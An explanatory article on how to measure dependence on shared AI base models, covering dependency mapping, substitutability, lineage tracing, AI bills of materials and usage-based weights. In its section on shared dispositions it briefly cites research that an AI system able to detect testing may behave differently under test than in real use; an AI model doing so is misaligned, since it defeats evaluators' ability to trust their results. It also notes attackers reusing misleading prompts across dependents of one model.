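# Measuring how much depends on one AI model, and what that says about risk

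## What it means to depend on one AI model

A base model is a large general-purpose AI model on which other people build models, products and agents. Its developer trains it once, on very large collections of text, images or other data, and many organisations then use it for tasks the developer never planned for. The best-known examples are the model families GPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google). Few organisations could make a base model. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, notes in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that banks and insurers often have to use someone else's generative model or go without one.

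Many AI applications depend on a few models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 widely used AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Nearly all of them ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes similar reliance in healthcare, finance and education, and warns that a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. Measuring this dependence means finding out what relies on a given model, how much harm its failure would cause, and how hard it would be to replace.

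### Four kinds of reliance

The closest kind of reliance is fine-tuning, in which an organisation takes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, and trains them further on its own material. If the developer has published the weights, the organisation can run the altered copy on its own computers, so an outage at the developer will not affect it. The original model's mistakes are harder to avoid, because, as Blier-Wong (2026) points out in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, an insurer's own claims may be too few to correct a false association the model learned in its original training, especially for rare claims.

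More often an organisation uses the model through an API, a paid interface that lets its software send requests to a server and get answers back. The organisation never holds the model's weights, and the provider can raise the price, retire the version or change how the service runs, sometimes without notice. Blier-Wong observes that a provider can change how much computing goes into each answer without changing the version name. Earlier test results may therefore overstate how well the current service performs.

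Others buy a finished product or agent that calls a model. HubSpot, a business software company, sells a tool called Breeze with which firms assemble their own agents. According to Staufer and colleagues, Breeze picks the model automatically and supports only OpenAI's. A firm that builds its customer service on Breeze has thus come to rely on OpenAI without ever choosing it. (Nine of the 30 agents in the index explicitly let the user pick among providers, so this is not universal.)

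Finally, some institutions, such as hospitals, banks and public offices, depend on products like these for their daily work. Their staff may not think of themselves as users of a base model.

### From a base model to a hospital

This invented example combines the four. A company offers a base model, M. A software firm calls M through the API to turn recordings of consultations into written notes. A second firm sells a discharge agent that reads those notes, drafts the letter to the patient's family doctor and books the follow-up appointment. A hospital uses the agent on its wards. The hospital's pharmacy also runs a fine-tuned copy of M on site to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations.

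Drawn on paper, with an arrow from each thing to whatever relies on it, this is a dependency graph:

M → note service → discharge agent → hospital wards

M → fine-tuned prescription checker → hospital pharmacy

Everything to the right of M is a dependent of M, because it needs M to do its work. The wards' reliance on M is a transitive dependency, meaning that it runs through intermediaries. The hospital has no contract with M's provider and may not know its name. Regulators call such a hidden supplier an nth-party provider. Ecosystem Graphs, an early catalogue from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), traces a real chain of this kind from the GPT-4 API through Microsoft 365 Copilot to Microsoft Word.

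Such chains can also be long. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 3,859 applications to the 2,975 models they use directly, and 2,059 of those models had just one application each. But developers often derive one model from another, and one such chain in the study ran 40 models deep. Counting only direct users leaves out anything that depends on a model through its derivatives, which can make the model look less important than it is.

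The arrows show which services rely on M, but not how critical each service is, meaning how much harm follows if it fails. If the discharge agent stops, nurses type letters by hand and patients go home late, but if the prescription checker stops, someone may get the wrong drug. The Financial Stability Board calls an AI service critical when its disruption could significantly impair a firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal duties. The Board adds that criticality differs between firms and changes over time. Criticality therefore has to be measured for each use of M, rather than once for M as a whole.

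Substitutability is how quickly, cheaply and fully a dependent can move to another model. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) offers one way to measure how fully. For each deployed model, it takes the next-best model from a different provider on the capability in question and records the gap in Elo points, a scale from chess that rates competitors by their results against one another. A 2-point gap means little loss of capability, and a 10-point gap means a noticeably larger one. The gap doesn't measure how quickly or cheaply a dependent could switch, and the paper adds that any fallback would first need its own security, legal and operational review. I expect that review would take a hospital longer than the technical switch.

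### Three ways a shared model can do harm

The most obvious problem is that M becomes unavailable. ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's chatbot Grok all went down on the morning of 3 September 2026. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, described outages as common but three at once as unusual. Those who depend on M can also lose access because of a new usage policy or the retirement of a version. Blier-Wong describes how several insurers at once could become unable to read claim documents, and so pay their customers late.

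In the invented hospital, an outage at M's provider stops the discharge agent but leaves the pharmacy's checker running. Three measurements describe the effects of such an outage. Reach is the number or share of end services that rely on M, directly or through other services. Terminal loss is the share of end services that would stop, which is smaller than reach if some have a working fallback. Substitutability determines how long the stopped services stay down.

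A shared error is harder to notice than an outage, because every service keeps running. Suppose M confuses two drugs with similar names. The note service writes down the wrong one, and the discharge agent copies it into the letter. The pharmacy's checker may miss the mistake because it also runs on M, so the hospital has less protection than it thought.

If two systems each get 5% of cases wrong and make mistakes independently, both will be wrong on 0.25% of cases. If they always get the same cases wrong, both will be wrong on 5%, twenty times as many. Finding where a real pair falls between those figures requires testing both systems on the same cases and comparing their mistakes. The dependency graph doesn't show how often their mistakes coincide. Blier-Wong cautions that insurers who fine-tune the same model differently, or feed its output into different calculations, may reach different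 decisions from the same error.

Blier-Wong proposes comparing predictions built on a shared component with predictions built on separately trained ones, keeping everything else fixed, and repeating the comparison after each insurer has fine-tuned. Monoculture is the state in which many actors rely on one model or on models that behave alike. Theorists of monoculture disagree about how much social harm follows from overlapping mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reviews evidence that systems with shared components reject the same people, while *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) casts doubt on the claim that monoculture makes such exclusion more likely.

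Security flaws belong under this heading too, at least for measurement. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) lists an exploited vulnerability, along with bias and outages, among the events that would affect every firm using a popular model at the same time. An attacker who finds wording that misleads M can try it on everything that depends on M.

The remaining channel is a shared disposition, a tendency to act in a particular way under certain conditions. Suppose M settles doubtful cases in favour of sending the patient home, though no single letter is wrong. In one hospital this tendency is hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between doctors, but across 500 hospitals it shifts discharge practice in one direction without anyone having decided on it. A disposition can also stay hidden during testing. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, warn that a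 system able to detect a test can behave differently in the test than in real use.

Comparing mistakes on everyday cases will not reliably reveal this tendency, since it may appear only in situations those cases leave out. Measuring it requires a behavioural test that puts the base model, and then the finished products, into chosen situations to see whether the same tendency appears in each. Little of that work is public. Only four of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues documented came with safety evaluations of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it. The Financial Stability Board treats misaligned systems, whose objectives or decisions diverge from what developers or users intended, as a vulnerability of the financial system, but says specific indicators for them are hard to identify so far.

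### Model, provider and host

"We depend on OpenAI" can mean relying on a particular model, on the company that develops it, or on the data centres that run it. Until April 2026 the distinction hardly mattered to many customers. The Next Web reported that Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, had gone to Microsoft for AI services because its Azure cloud was the only one offering OpenAI's models. Microsoft then gave up its exclusive right to resell OpenAI's products, and Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026) reports that Amazon announced its own offer a day later. OpenAI (2026) described this offer as a limited preview. According to Amazon (2026), by 9 July three GPT-5.6 models were on general sale through Bedrock, its marketplace for models, and ran on Bedrock's own serving software.

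A model with several hosts needs a separate count for each unit, because different troubles travel through each.

| Unit | What its customers share | Trouble that reaches them together |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The same weights, or copies derived from them | Errors, security flaws, values and dispositions |
| Provider | One company's prices, rules and release schedule | Price rises, new usage terms, retired versions |
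| Cloud host | The same data centres and serving software | Outages and shortages of capacity |

After a bad week, the hospital buys a second note service from another vendor as a backup. That vendor gets M through a different cloud, which protects the hospital against an outage at the first cloud but not against M's confusion of the two drugs. Two vendors that resell the same model also pass on the same model errors. Blier-Wong makes this point about insurers and recommends a fallback that does not use the shared model, such as a conventional calculation from structured records. A customer can also use several models and still depend on one host. Bedrock sells Claude, Meta's Llama, and models from Mistral and OpenAI, so a customer who spreads its work over four models there still has a single host.

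Even separate models on separate hosts may not be independent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models from different developers seem to process information in similar ways and may share weaknesses. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) treats the failure of one widely used model and the linked failure of several as separate levels of risk. In the September outages, three companies' services failed together, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reported that the providers had identified no common cause. The overlap may have been a coincidence, or it may have come from a shared supplier that the companies' customers can't see.

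Bank regulators also had to choose which unit to measure. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Global systemically important banks*, the international standard for identifying banks whose failure would damage the world economy, measures the whole corporate group, including subsidiaries, because it is meant to capture damage across borders. No single unit is enough for AI, because different channels of harm run through different units. Anyone measuring dependence therefore has to say which unit they counted and treat fine-tuned copies consistently. The Financial Stability Board found that some firms report a modified outside model as "third-party" and others report it as "internally developed". Under the second label, the hospital pharmacy's reliance on M would be missing from the statistics.

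### Centrality and hazard

Centrality is any number that expresses how important one point is in a network. For a base model, it indicates how much of the network a problem in that model would affect. Hazard is the chance that the problem happens. People easily confuse the two, but a high score on one is not by itself evidence about the other.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision deliberately scores a bank on the impact its failure would have and not on how likely it is to fail, so a very safe bank can be systemically important. Supervisors who use judgment to adjust a score must also leave out the bank's riskiness.

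Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve researchers writing in their own names, carry the banks' formula for expected credit losses over to AI agents:

expected harm = probability of harmful action × severity × blast radius

Blast radius is how far the consequences of a harmful action extend, and it plays the same role here as the amount lent does when a bank assesses the risk of a loan. The probability of a harmful action grows over the course of a task. If each step carries a chance *h* of a harmful action, the chance of at least one in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. At one in 10,000 per step, the chance over 1,000 steps is about 9.5%. Centrality affects the blast radius but does not affect *h*.

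Sharing a model can make the worst cases much worse without changing the expected harm. If 1,000 hospitals each use an independent model with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, an average of ten hospitals are hit each year, and the chance that more than 30 are hit in the same year is below one in a million. If all 1,000 use M, with the same 1% chance of failure, the average is still ten, but in 99 years out of 100 no hospital is hit, and in the remaining year they all fail at once and none can help the others. Nagaraj and Lee prove more generally that, with a shared model, the average loss in the worst cases cannot fall below a certain level, however many agents are added to the fleet. Their numerical settings are illustrative, and they leave calibration to real deployments as an open problem.

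Centrality can also raise or lower hazard. A central model is a better target because an attacker who breaks it once can exploit everything that depends on it. But Staufer and colleagues point out that evaluators can study each model more closely when there are only a few, and when a provider repairs a widely used model, everyone who adopts the new version benefits. The dependency graph doesn't show which effect is larger for a given model, so that has to be determined empirically.

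Centrality is therefore best read as a risk signal that calls for closer scrutiny, not as a forecast of harm. If M's share of hospital discharge services rose from 20% to 60% in a year, the rise would not show that M had become more likely to fail. It would be a reason to test M harder, ask the hospitals what they would do without it, and check whether the backups also run on M. No single hospital could detect the rise. *The AI Resilience Gap* stresses that individual firms cannot see that they share a dependency, so someone has to collect records from many of them.

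## Mapping what is built on a model

Nobody has a complete list of what runs on a given base model. The model's provider knows its customers but not what they resell, and a buyer such as a hospital knows its suppliers but often not its suppliers' suppliers. Anyone who wants the dependency graph has to piece it together from records made for other purposes, such as installation files, privacy notices and product announcements.

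Stanford researchers made an early attempt in March 2023, when *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Liao and Liang) introduced a public catalogue to help answer questions such as which products an outage of OpenAI's API would affect. The catalogue lists datasets, models and applications, and links two of these assets if someone needed one to build the other. It began with a little over 200 assets. By the time *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2024) described it in full, it held 112 datasets, 359 models and 97 applications from 117 organisations. That is enough applications to name some of the products an outage would affect, but far too few to count them, and the catalogue's totals have become more dated than its rules for recording links.

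### From end services back to the model

The mapper first has to choose whether to count model versions, model families or providers. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) treats two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 as unrelated roots, because Alibaba released each as a base model. Bommasani and colleagues put every size of Meta's Llama 3 in a single entry. Counting sizes separately makes a family look like several models with a modest number of dependents each, rather than one model with many. Recording the finest unit the evidence supports is safest, because a mapper can combine versions later but can't split an entry that reads only "Llama 3".

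The next step is to list the end services. This list is the denominator for reach, so it needs a rule for what to include. DoorDash, the delivery company, used such a rule when it answered questions from two committees of the US House of Representatives. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), DoorDash counted a model family as deployed in a "non-trivial" way once computing and serving it had cost at least $5,000, and 25 Chinese model families met that threshold. A spending threshold excludes experiments, but it would also exclude a small, cheap model that checks prescriptions, so a hospital would also need a rule based on criticality.

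The mapper then traces each service back to what it depends on, and does the same for each dependency, until they reach a model trained from scratch or run out of evidence. Working forward from the model finds only the dependents that somebody has already connected to it. Bommasani and colleagues record what each asset depends on because someone describing a product can usually find that out, while ChatGPT keeps gaining dependents that nobody has listed.

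Each link in the map needs its evidence recorded beside it. Bommasani and colleagues ask for a public source for every entry, have a maintainer check each change, and keep the full edit history. They concede that their graph shows all links the same way, even when the underlying relationships differ. This is a drawback for measuring dependence because API links and fine-tuned copies fail in different ways. The map of the invented hospital could therefore start as a table.

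| Link | Kind | Evidence | Last checked | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M → note service | API | Vendor's written answer, naming the version | October 2026 | Confirmed |
| Note service → discharge agent | API | Agent's technical manual | October 2026 | Confirmed |
| Discharge agent → wards | Product | Hospital's purchase records | November 2026 | Confirmed |
| M → prescription checker | Fine-tuned copy | Parent named in the model's own files | March 2026 | Confirmed, due for a recheck |
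| ? → backup note service | API | Web page that promises "generative AI" | November 2026 | Unknown |

The last row is the easiest to get wrong. The backup must run on some model, so its parent is unknown, which is different from having none. Under Bommasani and colleagues' rules, an annotator who looks for something and doesn't find it enters "None", or "Unknown" if the thing must exist. If the hospital deletes the row, the backup will look independent of M, when in fact it runs on M. Another mistake is to treat an undocumented model as a root. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), which predicts a model's performance from its ancestry, groups true base models with models of unknown lineage under "Other". In a dependency map, that category would add hundreds of false independent roots and make concentration look lower than it is.

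When some applications don't disclose which models they use, a model's share of use can only be given as a range. LLMSCBench, the July 2025 dataset behind *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, contains 3,859 applications, of which only 2,008 named their models. One of the most popular models, the image generator FLUX.1-dev, appears in 64. If the declared lists are complete, its share of direct use is between 1.7%, if none of the 1,851 undocumented applications use it, and 49.6%, if all of them do. The upper figure is implausibly high. Dividing 64 by 2,008 gives an estimate of 3.2%, but this assumes that undocumented applications use FLUX.1-dev at the same rate as documented ones, and anyone who uses the estimate should explain why that assumption is reasonable.

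### Family trees on Hugging Face

The richest public record of how models descend from one another is Hugging Face, a website where developers post models for others to download. It held 2.94 million public models at the time of the snapshot in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026). A developer who uploads an altered model can add a tag naming the model it was made from, and a program can follow these tags back through earlier generations.

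Laufer and colleagues mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models. The trees include fine-tuned models and three other kinds of descendant. Quantised models store the same weights less precisely so that they run on cheaper hardware. Adapters are small sets of extra weights added to the original, and merges combine the weights of two or more parents. IBM's Granite 3.1 has a family of 147 models over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, 13 are quantised copies, so the number of children is a poor measure of how many different things people have made from it. Only two of the 18 had descendants of their own, and both were fine-tuned.

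LLMSCBench starts with the 2,975 models that applications named and follows tags up to their ancestors and down to their descendants, which brings the total to 109,211 models. It traces 98,436 of these, or 90%, to 161 roots. This is good evidence that the ancestry of open models is concentrated, but weaker evidence about use, because the crawl included every tagged descendant whether or not anyone runs it. A root with thousands of abandoned fine-tunes therefore counts for more than a root with ten fine-tunes that hospitals rely on.

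Both studies depend on what developers chose to write down. About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues examined have no model card, the page that describes a model's purpose and origin, and missing cards are far more common among models with no recorded relatives. A model that appears isolated on the map is therefore often one that nobody documented. Derived models also tend to be less thoroughly documented. Their cards are on average about half as long as their parents' cards, and about 30% of derived models have cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated.

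When a model's parent tag is missing, the text of its card can sometimes identify the parent. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes a test on a dataset whose parent tags were missing. A simple program listed the model names in each card in the order they appeared. The list included the correct parent in 54.3% of cases, nearly always in first place. Combining the list with a method that predicts links from the rest of the graph worked better still, raising the average score from about 0.55 with the graph method alone to 0.83. A correct first guess scores 1, a correct second guess ½, and so on. However, the test needed models whose parents were on record, and an author who is hiding a model's parent will not mention it in the card.

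Licences are a poor guide to which model another was built on. Laufer and colleagues found that parent and child carry different licences in about 15% of pairs, so Meta's Llama licence doesn't reliably identify the models built on Llama. When the licences differ, the child's tends to be more permissive, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's.

Researchers are also trying to infer ancestry that nobody has declared. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) reports tests on five trees of seven to nine models each. The trees are two or three generations deep, far shorter than the longest real chains. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) uses declared tags as its most reliable ground truth. This is sensible, but it means the method is scored on models whose developers disclosed the parent. A developer who wanted to hide the parent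 may also have disguised the model. For now, an inferred parent is best marked on the map as suspected, with the method named next to it.

### Why an API call is harder to see than a library

A software library leaves a public trace because the program won't run without it. Python developers usually list the libraries a program needs in a file called requirements.txt, which the installer reads. Each library has its own list, so a program can follow the chain automatically to the end. LLMSCBench lists 6,089 library versions that applications named directly and another 2,773 that those libraries needed. It describes libraries as relatively easy to trace and models as harder, because tracing models meant relying on users' descriptions.

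When an application calls a model through an API, only the model's answers reach the customer's machine. The requirements file may list a client, a small library that sends the requests, but many clients can reach more than one company's models. A code sample in the LLMSCBench paper calls a version of Llama 3.1 through Portkey, a gateway to many providers, and the model's name appears only inside the request. If the developer changes that name, the application depends on a different model, but the requirements file stays the same. Developers often move the name into a private settings file, and then the public code shows only that the application calls some model.

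Anyone who searches public code for API use should therefore grade each result by how strong the evidence is. A provider's client library in the requirements file suggests a link to that provider. A request in the code makes the link more likely, and a model name in the request identifies the model, at least as of when the developer saved the file. None of this shows that anybody runs the program, since public code includes course exercises, abandoned experiments and copies of other people's projects.

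Companies usually keep the code of commercial products private. The products' API calls appear in the provider's billing records and the customer's own logs, which outsiders can't see. Even the hospital couldn't trace its dependence on M from its own logs, which would show traffic to the company that sells the discharge agent but not what that company sends on to M's provider.

### What vendors disclose

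Bommasani and colleagues found that many product announcements name only "generative AI" or a company such as OpenAI, not the model. A mapper can record the provider if it is named, but should enter "unknown" for the version. Vendors may have commercial reasons for not naming the model, although Bommasani and colleagues argue that competitors often already know which one it is.

Under the European Union's data protection regulation, a company that handles personal data for a client needs the client's authorisation before it passes the data to another company. Many software vendors therefore publish a list of these other companies, called subprocessors. If the discharge agent's vendor lists Anthropic, patient data may reach Anthropic. But the list usually doesn't name the model, and the entry may be for an optional feature that the hospital has switched off. A vendor that buys its model through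 a cloud marketplace may list only the cloud company. A vendor that runs downloaded weights on its own computers sends no data to the model's developer, so it has no reason to list the developer.

Registers of agents fill part of this gap by describing finished products. The 2025 AI Agent Index names the model family for most of its 30 agents and records whether the user can choose another. It does not show who has deployed them, and it omits agents that banks or hospitals build for themselves. Some of these in-house agents appear in the registers of technology providers that financial supervisors collect, which cover private contracts.

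### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the parts in a piece of software. A bill of materials for AI also lists models, training data and licences. If the backup's vendor had provided one, the hospital could have quickly replaced the question mark in its table.

Governments have backed the idea for some years. In 2023 the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote that AI models and their dependencies belong in software bills of materials, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) set out minimum elements for such a list, beyond those for ordinary software. The guidance is voluntary, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, writes in *Software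 bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) that it expects the guidance to change as the technology does.

Erfan and colleagues tested how complete such a list would be if generated from currently public information. They ran an open-source generator on the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads and scored each list out of 100 for the share of fields filled in, with penalties for missing important ones. The average score was 54, and the best was under 69. Every list had the basic fields that identify the model, but only 39% listed any training data and 17% listed any technical limitations.

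Even these scores overstate the quality of the documentation. Nearly every list had a description of the model, but the description went beyond placeholder text in only 211 of the 97,940 lists. The score also gives no separate credit for naming the parent model, so a list can score fairly well and still be useless for tracing ancestry. A buyer who asks a vendor for a bill of materials should ask specifically for the base model, its version and the company that hosts it. The study covers only public models, and a list generated from a model's page doesn't show which products contain that model.

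### What hobbyist applications leave out

LLMSCBench contains applications that developers have posted on Hugging Face, and most have a small audience. About 2,500 of the 3,859 had 50 likes or fewer, and only 64 had more than 1,000. Image generators were the most popular type. LLMSCBench would not include a bank's claims system or a hospital's discharge agent.

The missing applications probably rely on different models. Hugging Face's field for an application's models links to models on the same site, which do not include the commercial versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. If an application calls one of these, its developer either leaves the field empty or lists only the minor components. Nearly all the products in the AI Agent Index ran on those three families. FLUX.1-dev would therefore be near the top of a ranking based on LLMSCBench but might not appear in one based on the agent index.

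Collecting more hobbyist applications would not help, because the problem is who posts there. A public demonstration also can't show whether a firm has a working fallback, how many people rely on the service or what happens to them when it stops. The family trees apply more widely, since large companies download open models too. Once a mapper knows that a company runs a version of Qwen, the trees show which other models descend from the same parent.

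### A base model under another name

In November 2026 two House committees published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. Its most useful example for mapping dependence is Cursor, a popular tool for writing software. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, sells a flagship model called Composer 2 under its own brand. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Anysphere built Composer 2 on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and that this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. Until then, a firm whose programmers used Composer 2 could have believed it had no connection with Moonshot. A list of Anysphere's subprocessors might not have revealed the connection, because a company can run downloaded weights without sending Moonshot any data.

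Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. According to IANS, Airbnb and DoorDash told the investigators that they had no contracts with Chinese developers and had not paid them any money. Contracts and invoices, which most organisations use to keep track of suppliers, would therefore not show that a company relies on such a model.

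The House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026) conclude that Chinese open-weight models are widely used in the American economy "but much of that use is hard to track". The evidence about the three companies is strong because it comes largely from their own documents and answers, which ordinary researchers have no power to demand. The evidence for wide use across the economy is weaker. Bot Mutiny supports that claim partly with the figure that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the previous year, but one engineer can download a model many times without deploying it. The committees also call the three companies illustrative rather than exhaustive.

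The chairmen chose these cases because they want American alternatives to Chinese models. The same thing would happen with an American or French base model whenever a company can adapt it and sell it under a new name. The chairmen's proposed remedies include a provenance standard and an AI bill of materials, and either would have to cover renamed models to catch a case like Composer 2.

### Common errors in the finished map

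Links go out of date quickly. Bommasani and colleagues counted more than 50 new datasets, models and applications in a single week of May 2024, and a product that launched on one model may have moved to another since. Every link therefore needs a last-checked date. A mapper with limited time should first recheck the links that the most services depend on.

If a developer uploads a copy of M under a new name and leaves out the parent tag, the copy will look like a new root. A merged model has several parents, so a service that runs on it counts toward the reach of each. Suppose that of 100 services, 40 run on M, 30 run on another model, N, and 20 run on a merge of the two. M then has a reach of 60 and N a reach of 50, although only 90 services use either. Both figures are correct, but adding them counts the 20 services on the merge twice. Laufer and colleagues expect that as merging spreads,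 nearly all the models on Hugging Face could end up in one connected family. Being in the same family as M would then mean very little.

Another common mistake is to count every integration as a dependency. A product may advertise support for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google when a given customer uses only one of them. DoorDash's engineers downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, but that does not mean DoorDash needs all six. The map should record which model a service uses by default, who can change it, and whether the service works without it.

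Undeclared distillation is the hardest case. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the answers of a teacher model. Three US agencies assessed in September 2026 that six leading Chinese developers had done this to American models on an industrial scale, according to Bot Mutiny. Researchers disagree on whether distillation makes the student a descendant of the teacher, so two careful maps could show the same model differently. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it inherits another's weights, so a student trained from scratch has no parent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* treats Hugging Face's fine-tuning tag as covering distillation.

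Distillation is better mapped as its own kind of link, because an outage or price rise at the teacher's provider does not affect the student, but the student may inherit the teacher's mistakes and habits. Only tests on both models can show how many it inherited. If the developer denies the distillation or has not commented, the map should show the link as suspected and name who alleged it.

Old links and optional integrations make a model look more important than it is, while renamed copies, undocumented products and hidden distillation make it look less important. These errors do not cancel out, and their balance can differ enough between models to change their ranking. Even an incomplete map can overstate how much depends on a model, so it is unsafe to treat it as a minimum.

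A mapper can estimate both kinds of error. To estimate the share of false links, the mapper can recheck 100 random links against the original evidence. If 12 are wrong, the rate for the whole map is probably between about 7% and 20%. To estimate the number of missing dependents, the mapper can compare two separately compiled sources. For example, subprocessor lists might include 60 products that run on M and a survey of hospitals 50, with 30 in both. The survey then includes half of the listed products. If it also includes half of all products that run on M, there are about 100 in total, and 20 are missing from both sources. This calculation assumes that being in one source doesn't make a product more likely to be in the other. Well-known products tend to appear in both, so the true number missing is probably higher.

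## Weighing dependencies with usage data

In a dependency graph without weights, every link counts equally. In the invented hospital, the link to a tool that sorts email counts as much as the link to the pharmacy's prescription checker. A weight is a number on a link that shows how much work passes along it, or how much harm losing the link would cause.

The main candidate weights are users, requests, tokens, spending and the share of a firm's critical tasks. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that models read and write and that providers usually charge for. *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, a review of company-level data, argues that AI datasets capture different things and can lead to different conclusions. The choice of weight can also change the conclusions drawn from a dependency map.

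Suppose the hospital also uses two small models. P sorts incoming email, and Q approves payments to suppliers. Their figures for one month might look like this:

| Measure | P (email) | Q (payments) | P's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 600,000 | 2,000 | 99.7% |
| Tokens | 900 million | 6 million | 99.3% |
| Spending | $90 | $60 | 60% |
| Critical tasks | 0 | 1 | 0% |

P ranks first on every measure except the last. But if P fails, staff sort their own email, whereas a bad mistake by Q sends the hospital's money to the wrong account.

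### Users

User counts are the easiest figures to find because companies often announce them. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Alphabet said a month later that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. These figures are not comparable because they cover different periods. Someone who opens an app once in October is counted in the monthly total but in only one of the weekly totals, so OpenAI's monthly figure must be at least 1.2 billion and is probably higher. Many people also use both companies' products, so adding the counts would count them twice.

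A user count works well for questions about people who talk to a chatbot directly, such as how many might receive the same bad advice. It works badly for models inside other services. A patient who gets a letter from the discharge agent never logs in to M, and the agent's vendor may have a single account that serves 500 hospitals. Businesses also often use models with little human involvement. In its September 2025 Economic Index, Anthropic classed 77% of business uses of its API as automation, compared with about 50% of uses of its Claude.ai chat service.

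### Requests and tokens

Request counts show how many requests to a model would fail during an outage, but the amount of work per request varies. One agent may make 50 requests to book an appointment, while another program sends 500 patient records in a single request.

Token counts measure how much text a model processes, which helps in judging whether other providers would have enough capacity to take over the work. But models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and some write much longer answers than others. A model that reasons at length before it answers also uses more tokens, whether or not the task is important.

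The best public data that cover many providers come from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to hundreds of models. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* gives DeepSeek 31.8% of text requests in the week beginning 2 November 2026, followed by OpenAI with 19.3% and Google with 13.6%. Anthropic had 5.8% and Tencent 2.3%. In the weekly token ranking on the same page, a DeepSeek model was also first, with 58 trillion tokens, but Tencent's Hy4 was second with 18.9 trillion, and no Google model was in the top ten. The rankings differ partly because the token ranking lists each model version separately, so a company with several moderately popular models can have none in the top ten.

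These rankings also change quickly. In the week to 9 September, Tencent's Hy4 preview led OpenRouter's token ranking and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was second. Six days later their order had reversed, and by November newer versions had replaced both in the top ten. Official monitoring is much slower. The Financial Stability Board found that fewer than half of the financial authorities it surveyed collected data on AI every year, and none more often.

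OpenRouter's customers are not typical of the economy. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes them as mostly app developers, many at young companies, and reports that programming made up nearly half of recent token use. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, but its limitations section says the data leave out enterprise use, closed internal systems and models that organisations run themselves. These gaps make it hard to accept the paper's description of the platform as a representative lens on how people use these models. Although DeepSeek's 31.8% is good evidence about what OpenRouter's customers use, it is very weak evidence about what hospitals use.

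Token volume is also a poor guide to what is at stake. Aubakirova and colleagues found that role-play, in which people write stories or talk with fictional characters, used nearly as many tokens as programming and far more than health or finance.

For its June 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) matched work conversations with Claude to the occupations that usually perform those tasks. Conversations matched to better-paid occupations tended to use more tokens, but pharmacists were an exception. They earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about their tasks used about one-twentieth as many tokens. Weighting links by tokens would therefore probably put the hospital's pharmacy near the bottom of the ranking. The comparison covers only Claude's chat service and Cowork, an agent product, so the pattern could differ for software that calls Claude automatically.

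### Spending

Measuring usage by spending, which is tokens multiplied by price, gives very cheap models less weight than counting tokens does. In Aubakirova and colleagues' data, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost about $0.15 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-4 about $34. Gemini 2.0 Flash processed roughly 1,400 times as many tokens as GPT-4, so customers spent only about six times as much on it.

The price people pay for a model's help is weak evidence of how critical the task is. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that people pay more for help with health and finance because they need accuracy, but legal work does not fit this explanation. Demirer and colleagues found that OpenRouter customers paid an average of $0.16 per million input tokens for legal tasks in late 2025, slightly less than for translation. They paid $1.40 for search engine optimisation, which helps websites rank higher in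 search results, even though a mistake in a contract can cost far more than a badly ranked web page.

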